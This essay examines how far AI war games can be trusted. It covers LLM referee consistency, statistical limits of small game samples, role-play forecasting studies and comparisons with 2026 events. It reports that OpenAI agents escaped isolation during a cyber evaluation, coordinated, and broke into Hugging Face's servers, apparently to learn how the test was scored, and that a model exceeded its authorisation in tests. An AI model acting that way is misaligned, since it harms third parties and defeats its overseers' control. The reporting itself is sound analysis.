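The game is about an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its seven roles, including the laboratory, the investigators and a regulator, all follow a fixed script. Epstein took 378 actions from nine games and had different referees rule on them while keeping every die roll the same, so that any change in outcome was due to the referee.

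Each player states the odds that an action will succeed and gives arguments for and against. Under the rigid method, a formula turns the odds into a target for a 20-sided die, and the arguments can modify the roll. In one case, a player claimed a 60 percent chance, which set the target at 9. The die showed 10 and the arguments added 2, so the action succeeded with a total of 12. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was free to set its own target, chose 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the same 10 failed.

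Epstein tested Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with this free method and with the semi-rigid one, where the model may adjust the rulebook's target. He also tried a panel of four models from different developers, whose median estimate decides. He had the two single referees rule on the same actions again to find out how consistent they were.

| Method | Outcomes that differ from the rulebook's | Outcomes that change when the same model rules again |
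|---|---|---|
| Semi-rigid | 5% | 3–6% |
| Free | 12% | 14–16% |
| Panel of four | 11% | Not tested |

Under the free method, rerunning the same model changed almost as many outcomes as replacing it with a competitor's model. The difference was only about three percentage points, and nine games are too few to be sure it is real.

The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, changing 24 failures to successes and 16 successes to failures. The total number of successes therefore rose by only eight, so someone who checked only whether the referee was too generous would have noticed little.

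The game's conclusions held up better across referees when they rested on more rulings. Under the rulebook, players in all nine games adopted a condition on releasing future agents. That finding rests on 190 rulings and held in the first run of every referee. Another finding, that the next generation of AI agents takes up its predecessors' work, rests on 15 rulings. It held in six games under the rulebook and in six to nine under the other referees, and the result changed whenever Epstein ran the same referee again. Anyone who publishes a war game could use its log to count the rulings behind each conclusion, whether the umpire was a person or a machine.

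The game has no correct answers, so these results show how stable the rulings were but not how accurate. The rigid method has an obvious flaw because it starts from the player's own odds, so a player who claims a 90 percent chance gets a target of 3 instead of 9. The free referees depended less on such claims, which may justify some inconsistency. The models were also poor at expressing doubt. Members of the panel could answer that they weren't sure, but none did in 1,511 rulings, and the panel was no more likely to depart from the rulebook when its members disagreed widely.

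Epstein founded the Long Game Project, a consultancy that designs and runs war games, and he declares that it could profit if more people adopted these methods. The project also built the game and the software he tested. He used Claude to write the analysis scripts and draft the paper, and a version of Claude was one of the referees. He discloses all this and offers the logs on request, but the software isn't public.

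Unsurprisingly, a referee with a fixed starting point is more consistent, as Epstein expected. The size of the difference is new, and someone with no stake in the result needs to check it. Epstein plans to have two experienced wargamers rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the models' decisions. This would give a first idea of whether the models differ from human umpires more than human umpires differ from each other.

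## How far the results of games carry over to real conflicts

Epstein drew his conclusions from nine games, RAND reported on Robot Insurgency after four runs, and the Pentagon played Proud Prophet once. Such small numbers are normal in war gaming. War on the Rocks points out that other sciences would not accept so few runs with so many uncontrolled variables, but concedes that game designers rarely have the resources for more. With so few runs, a pattern may be due to chance. Even a result that held up in a thousand more runs could still come from the rules or the choice of players. Researchers therefore ask about external validity, the degree to which a game's result also holds outside the game.

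### What four runs or 43 games can show

In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, players tried to work out who was behind the attack. Suppose that a share p of all the groups RAND might have invited would do the same. If the groups are independent, the chance that four in a row do so is p × p × p × p. The lowest p that would still produce four out of four one time in twenty is:

p⁴ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/4) = 0.47

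If four out of four groups do the same thing, the one-sided 95 percent lower bound on the share of all groups that would do it is slightly under half. If 14 out of 14 did it, the bound would be 81 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the analysts chose the topic before play, but RAND's analysts drew up their list afterwards, from what they had heard. Smith and colleagues list 19 items: seven issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks. If each item came up in half of all groups, independently of the others, there would be a 71 percent chance that at least one came up in all four runs. Nine did, which is hard to explain by luck, although some items overlap. For example, the wish to shut down dangerous machines appears as both an issue and a capability.

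In 43 games of Intelligence Rising, no team delayed deploying transformative AI over imminent safety concerns. If teams delay in a share p of games, the chance of seeing no delay in 43 independent games is (1 − p)⁴³. The highest p that would still produce this result one time in twenty is:

(1 − p)⁴³ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/43) = 0.067

Delay could therefore still happen in up to about 7 percent of games, a bound that can be approximated by dividing 3 by the number of games. The study has written forms for only 17 of the games, and counting only those raises the bound to 16 percent.

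The 43 games weren't independent either, because they shared three facilitators and many of the players came from the same circles. Survey researchers correct for this kind of overlap by working out how many independent games would carry the same information:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of games, k is the number of games per facilitator, and r measures how much games with the same facilitator resemble each other, from 0 (no more than any other games) to 1 (completely). Nobody has measured r for Intelligence Rising. With 14 games per facilitator and an r of only 0.1, the 43 games give about as much information as 19 independent ones, and the bound rises from 7 to about 15 percent. Delay was clearly rare under these rules, but the record can't show that it never happens.

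Comparisons need many more games. Suppose a designer suspects that players escalate in 30 percent of games when they know who attacked them and in 60 percent when they don't. The designer wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists, and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in either direction. With a and b for the two rates and c for their average, the number of games needed in each condition is:

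n = [1.96 × √(2c(1 − c)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² ÷ (a − b)²

To tell 30 percent from 60 percent, the designer would need 1.94² ÷ 0.3², or 42 games in each condition and 84 in all. With 13 players per game and nobody playing twice, that is almost 1,100 people. RAND played 52 games in about a year, spread over nine scenarios. Telling 30 percent from 40 percent would take 356 games in each condition, and no programme with human players comes close to that number.

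The formula counts games rather than players because 13 people arguing in one room produce one recommendation. The 29 players in the two CSIS rooms may therefore have provided little more than two independent observations.

More runs would make all of these estimates more precise, but only for the same game with the same kind of players. A thousand more sessions of Intelligence Rising would establish how often its players delay, but would provide no evidence about whether a real chief executive would do the same.

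### War games run as experiments

Some political scientists have redesigned war games so that they can at least identify what caused a result. They change only one detail between groups, a design Bartels calls alternative-conditions games. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, recommend the method for rare events and for subjects where evidence is hard to observe, such as decisions about nuclear weapons. They also emphasise the ecological validity of war games, meaning how closely a study's setting resembles the real one.

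Researchers can also run surveys as experiments, but someone answering a survey about a crisis has no opponent and does not have to deal with the consequences of their answers. Reddie (2024), in a set of lecture slides, gives interaction between players as the advantage of war games over surveys.

In Lin-Greenberg's 2022 article *Wargame of Drones*, national security professionals played through a crisis in which the enemy shot down one of their aircraft. Some groups lost a crewed aircraft and others lost a drone, and the groups that lost a drone showed more restraint. Because the scenario was invented, the game can't predict how often such incidents lead to war. But every group played the same scenario apart from the type of aircraft, so the scenario can't explain the difference between them.

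Schneider's International Crisis Wargame is larger, and *Wargaming as a Methodology* (Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer, 2021) presents it as a model for experimental war gaming. Some groups had a way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system, and some learned that their own system had a weakness. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by the same three researchers, reports results from 580 players. Fear about a weakness in their own system gave players no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Confidence in their ability to hack the enemy was more dangerous, because it encouraged them to attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. If the players formed groups of five, there were about 116 games, enough to detect a large difference but not a small one.

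This result is relevant to RAND's Cyber Surprise, whose players wanted to use their access to Chinese networks before they lost it. RAND gave every group the same disappearing access, so it could not separate the effects of having access and losing it. Schneider's design could separate them with two changes to the scenario, but it would need many more groups.

Reddie and his colleagues put their game SIGNAL online to get more players. In each game, three players lead fictional countries, and the designers vary whether the nuclear powers have low-yield weapons as well as large ones. Anyone with a browser can take part, so players are easier to recruit than officials, but they may have little in common with a cabinet. Reddie's slides still list this as an open question, along with the effects of abstract rules, the number of players, and playing on a screen instead of around a table.

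#### Do experts and students differ?

In Pauly's Cold War records, students were much less cautious than officials. Evidence from outside war gaming suggests the gap may often be smaller. Joshua Kertzer's 2022 article *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* pools 162 cases in which researchers tested the same experimental treatment on political elites and on the general public. He concludes that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions.

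Both findings can be true. Suppose officials use force in 20 percent of games when they know who attacked them and in 35 percent when they don't, while students do so in 50 and 65 percent. The students are far more aggressive, but not knowing the attacker adds 15 percentage points in both groups. Students could then stand in for officials in a study of whether attribution matters, but not in a study of how often a government would use force. Most findings from AI games are likewise about how often players attack, cheat or race, and those rates depend heavily on who plays.

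Random assignment also can't remove a bias that affects every group. According to War on the Rocks, games give players a strong bias towards action that they wouldn't have in real life. People who have given up an afternoon for a crisis want to do something about it. If this adds 20 percentage points to the rate of escalation in both conditions, the difference between them may still be accurate, but both rates will be too high. According to the same essay, most games presented as analytic lack both enough control games and a proper measure of the statistical significance of their results.

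### Role-play compared with real decisions

The most direct way to test whether a game's results carry over to real conflicts is to have people play out a real conflict whose outcome they don't know, then compare their decision with the real one. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, did this with a series of conflicts, most of them about money.

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) begins with a company that ignored the result of a game. In 1999, when New Zealand was about to split up its state electricity generator, a competitor, Contact Energy, had its executives play the managers of the companies in the new market. The players behaved so differently from what the executives thought sensible that the executives dismissed the exercise. A manager later told Green that it had correctly predicted what happened, "as we were to find out to our cost".

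Green chose real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise. Each role-player, usually a student, received a role and then a description of the conflict. The players met the other parties and negotiated, typically for up to an hour, then matched their decision to one on a short list. Other students read the same material and chose the decision they thought most likely. Green also e-mailed 558 addresses, mostly of game theorists, and 21 people sent back forecasts. Across six conflicts, role-play was right 64 percent of the time, the game theorists 37 percent and the students who only read the material 28 percent. Choosing at random would have been right 27 percent of the time.

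Two of the published comments on this study suggested that game theory might do better on other kinds of conflict. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, therefore added three conflicts of types that game theorists had written about. He also dropped one of the original six. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the resulting eight.

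| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners argue over revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| A manufacturer wants to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A telephone company tries to take over a smaller one | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| A steelmaker's managers disagree about new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
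| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria come close to war over a dam | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Few people would have guessed these results. Before some of his talks, Green asked 77 academics, students, managers and others how accurate they expected each method to be. Their median answers were 50 percent for game theorists, 40 percent for role-play and 30 percent for students' judgement.

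The averages come from 105 role-plays, but the relevant sample is the eight conflicts. Role-play did better than the game theorists in all eight. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be 0.5⁸, or 0.4 percent. By the bound used for Robot Insurgency, the result is compatible with role-play doing better in as few as 69 percent of similar conflicts.

A sponsor would normally run several role-plays and look at the most common result. This matched the actual outcome in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. Less common results can also be useful. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, recalls using both role-play and unaided judgement to forecast a negotiation over a journal's royalties. Role-play put the chance of a cancelled contract at 42 percent, and unaided judgement put it at 12 percent.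 The parties did cancel. Most of the role-plays had failed to predict this, but anyone who looked at the percentages would have prepared for it.

#### Objections and replies

Green dropped the conflict that suited game theorists best, in which a drug company's board has to decide what to do about a harmful product. The game theorists were right 84 percent of the time and the role-players 76 percent. Armstrong had argued for leaving this conflict out because the consumers never appear, so the parties don't interact. Although Armstrong drew this distinction after seeing the results, it is sensible and useful for war games, since it suggests that role-play helps when the parties respond to each other.

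Armstrong wasn't a disinterested reviewer either. Much of the data on four of the original conflicts came from his own research, and he writes that, with an editor's permission, he told Green the journal would accept the paper if Green answered the reviewers' substantive concerns. He asks for someone who believes in game theory to repeat the study. Green (2002) asks for the same in *Embroiled in a conflict*, his reply to the commentators, but maintains that their concerns don't threaten his conclusion.

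Green also concedes that there is no evidence his game theorists built formal models. In the first study they spent about 40 minutes on each conflict. He therefore compared role-play with the judgement of people who know game theory, which isn't quite the same as comparing it with the theory. Their wrong forecasts, such as one about a football strike, don't refute formal models like RAND's models of the AI race.

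A 2016 blog post on the debate, *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability*, summarises two other responses. Gary Bolton objected that role-play itself depends on game theory, because someone has to understand a conflict's structure to design the roles. George Wright suggested that people have relevant experience of conflicts but recognise it only once they are involved in one. Wright's explanation fits a later result in *Role Thinking*, for which Green asked people to consider how each party would see the conflict, without playing it out. Naval postgraduate students were right 31 percent of the time and less experienced students 33 percent, both close to chance. This suggests that thinking about the other parties' views is not enough, and that most of role-play's accuracy comes from the interaction between players.

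Hindsight may also have affected the results. For most of the conflicts, the researchers listed the possible decisions after the real one had been made, and knowing the outcome may have led them to hint at it unintentionally in their descriptions. But the students who used only their judgement read the same descriptions and did little better than chance, so any hints can't have been obvious.

The players in Green's game of the nurses' dispute were 20 groups of students and two groups of experienced negotiators, managers and mediators. Sixteen of the student groups reached the real decision. Neither professional group reached an agreement within an hour and a half, but both named the real decision when Green asked how the talks would have ended. Two groups are too few for a comparison, but the students clearly didn't need a career in industrial relations to play their roles well. Experience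 doesn't help much with unaided forecasts either. innovations-report's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* quotes Green's verdict that experts' predictions about conflicts "are of little value in terms of accuracy".

#### Why the 62 percent doesn't apply to an AI race

Only one of Green's conflicts involved a risk of war. Iraq depended on the Euphrates, Syria had dammed it, and both countries had sent troops to the border. Nine of ten role-plays correctly predicted that Syria would release more water, as did six of eight game theorists. The gap between the two methods was the smallest in Green's table, and one or two different answers could have closed it. The result is encouraging for war games, but it comes from a single case.

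Green's players also started from facts. The dam, the troops and the Saudi mediator existed, and a decision was close. Players in a game about AGI start from what the designers believe about a technology that nobody has built. If the designers are wrong about how quickly a rival could catch up, even players who behave realistically will reach the wrong decision. Role-play might do well on a narrower dispute that is already under way, such as whether an AI company will give outside inspectors access to its unreleased models, because the parties and their interests are known and the outcome will be clear within months.

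### The AI games and the events of 2026

Readers can compare the Newport games, SIGMA and the pandemic exercises with what happened years later. The AI games are more recent, but several events of 2026 resemble parts of them.

#### The attack on Hugging Face

RAND ran Robot Insurgency in the spring of 2025 and set it in late 2025 or early 2026. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an incident that Epstein later turned into a game. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes how the company traced the attack to its own agents. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published its findings the same month in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other during a cyber evaluation, and about 700 joined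 the attack.

| | Robot Insurgency | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Vehicles, robots, water and power; 26 people die | The servers of one company |
| Attackers | Uncontrolled AI agents of unknown origin | OpenAI's agents, during a test |
| Attribution | After about a week | On 20 July, a week after the attack ended |
| Source of the attribution | The control team | OpenAI |
| Motive | Unknown; the agents don't communicate | Apparently to find out how the test was scored |

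Some of what RAND's players asked for looks well chosen in light of the real incident in July. They expected the government to depend on private companies to analyse an AI attack, because the companies employ most of the experts and the owners of the affected networks hold the data. In July, the crucial information did come from the company that ran the agents. The players also wanted a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack, and the investigators in July had to ask much the same question.

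In another respect the game was harder than reality. RAND's players faced agents that gave no clue to their goals, and the players asked for a way to understand a rogue agent's psychology. METR, by contrast, could examine more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents in July had exchanged. A government can't count on having such evidence, since future agents may hide their communications or leave no records. But investigators who prepare only for that case may neglect to preserve the logs when they do exist.

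The exercise's main finding remains untested. RAND's players feared that the United States would mobilise against China when it needed China's help. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody and didn't force a president to choose between mobilising against China and seeking its help. A similar attack on a power grid would be a much better test.

The two events are also less independent than they look. Smith and colleagues chose rogue agents because people already discussed AI-enabled cyberattacks and the loss of control over AI as serious risks. Someone who had read the same discussions could have expected such an incident without playing the game.

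#### Pauses and a withdrawn pledge

After the attack, OpenAI slowed down several times. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September, says it also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Later in September, after further incidents, it stopped other work on its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only once the company was confident in additional safeguards (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*). Reuters then reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety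 tests, WSJ reports*).

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons with rivals close behind, while no team in Intelligence Rising delayed deployment. This doesn't necessarily contradict the game's finding, which concerns radically transformative AI, because nobody has shown that GPT-6.1 Astra is such a system. OpenAI can also sell its next release, while a team on the last turn has no later release to sell. The pauses in training are closer to those that some players took before they reached AGI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues called the players' pauses perhaps less realistic, but the events of summer 2026 suggest that they are more realistic than the designers thought.

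The pauses also followed actual break-ins, whereas players in Intelligence Rising usually had to decide before anyone had seen the risk, and the die roll that revealed it also ended the game. A version where an unsafe system first causes a smaller accident, with several turns left to play, would be closer to what happened at OpenAI. If teams in that version often waited, that would suggest the original result depended more on when the warning comes than on how much companies care about safety.

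By contrast, Semafor reported in February 2026, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, had withdrawn its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This resembles the reasoning of a war game team that deploys because a rival might otherwise do so first.

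But in August, six months after withdrawing a general promise to pause, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. People can cite the February decision as evidence that companies race and the August one as evidence that they don't. Neither decision concerned a finished system that would end the race, so they can't settle what a company would do with one.

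#### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Agreements between rivals were rare and fragile in the game Intelligence Rising. In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US and China agreed to keep talking about AI. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the US government had announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November.

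The incident channel is much like the back channel that all four groups in Robot Insurgency wanted. It doesn't contradict the failed treaties in Intelligence Rising, because neither side has promised to slow down. Four days after the announcement, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*). Rivals can easily agree to warn each other about accidents, because neither has to give up its place in the race. The games predict trouble later, when an agreement requires a government to give up something valuable that it could secretly keep, and no such agreement exists yet.

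#### Why a resemblance isn't a successful prediction

None of the AI games included a probability for an attack by rogue agents, a shelved model or a summit, so their accuracy can't be measured the way a weather forecaster's can. Rogue agents have appeared in the real world, which shows that RAND's designers chose a relevant subject, but not that the players' reactions were realistic.

In a long series of games, such as the 318 at Newport, at least one is also likely to resemble a later real event by chance. Suppose each of RAND's nine scenarios had an independent 10 percent chance of resembling an event in the following year. The chance of at least one match would be 61 percent, even if the designers had no special insight. People will remember Robot Insurgency because of what happened in July 2026, but in another RAND scenario an AI-generated virus escapes, and no such virus has caused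 a pandemic. A fair count has to include the scenarios without a match, although it may be too early to judge most of them.

A match between a game and a real event also has to be precise. In both Robot Insurgency and the Hugging Face incident, AI agents attacked computers and the culprit was unclear at first, but only the game involved attacks on infrastructure worldwide and governments nearly turning on each other.

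A real event that matches a game supports the game only to the extent that the event would have been less likely if the game were wrong. Suppose a reader thinks a game is equally likely to describe the AI race well or badly. Suppose also that an incident like the one in July had a 50 percent chance of happening if the game is right, and a 30 percent chance if it is wrong, because AI agents were becoming more capable in any case. After the incident, the reader should put the chance that the game is right at 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.15), or 62.5 percent, which is a modest increase for such a striking resemblance. If both chances had been 50 percent, the reader's estimate would not have changed.

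The same caution applies when real events seem to contradict a game. OpenAI's pauses don't refute a game about the last weeks before AGI, just as the attack on Hugging Face doesn't confirm one about a worldwide insurgency.

A real test would have to begin before the outcome is known, and Green wanted more research on conflicts that are still unresolved. The exchange due by November would be a suitable case. Researchers could list four possible outcomes: the two sides don't meet, they meet without agreeing on anything new, they adopt rules for reporting incidents, or they accept a limit on AI development. Ten groups could then play the American and Chinese delegations, with Chinese players on the Chinese side if possible, while other people read the same briefing and guess the outcome without playing. The researchers would publish both sets of forecasts before the meeting.

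One correct prediction from role-play would prove little, since a random guess has a one in four chance of being right. But negotiations over AI, disputes between companies and regulators, and decisions about releasing models now come up every few months. With eight or ten such cases, researchers could find out whether role-play is as accurate for AI as it was for the conflicts involving nurses, football players and the water of the Euphrates. They still wouldn't know whether it works for the final stage of a race to AGI, because there is no real case to compare it with.
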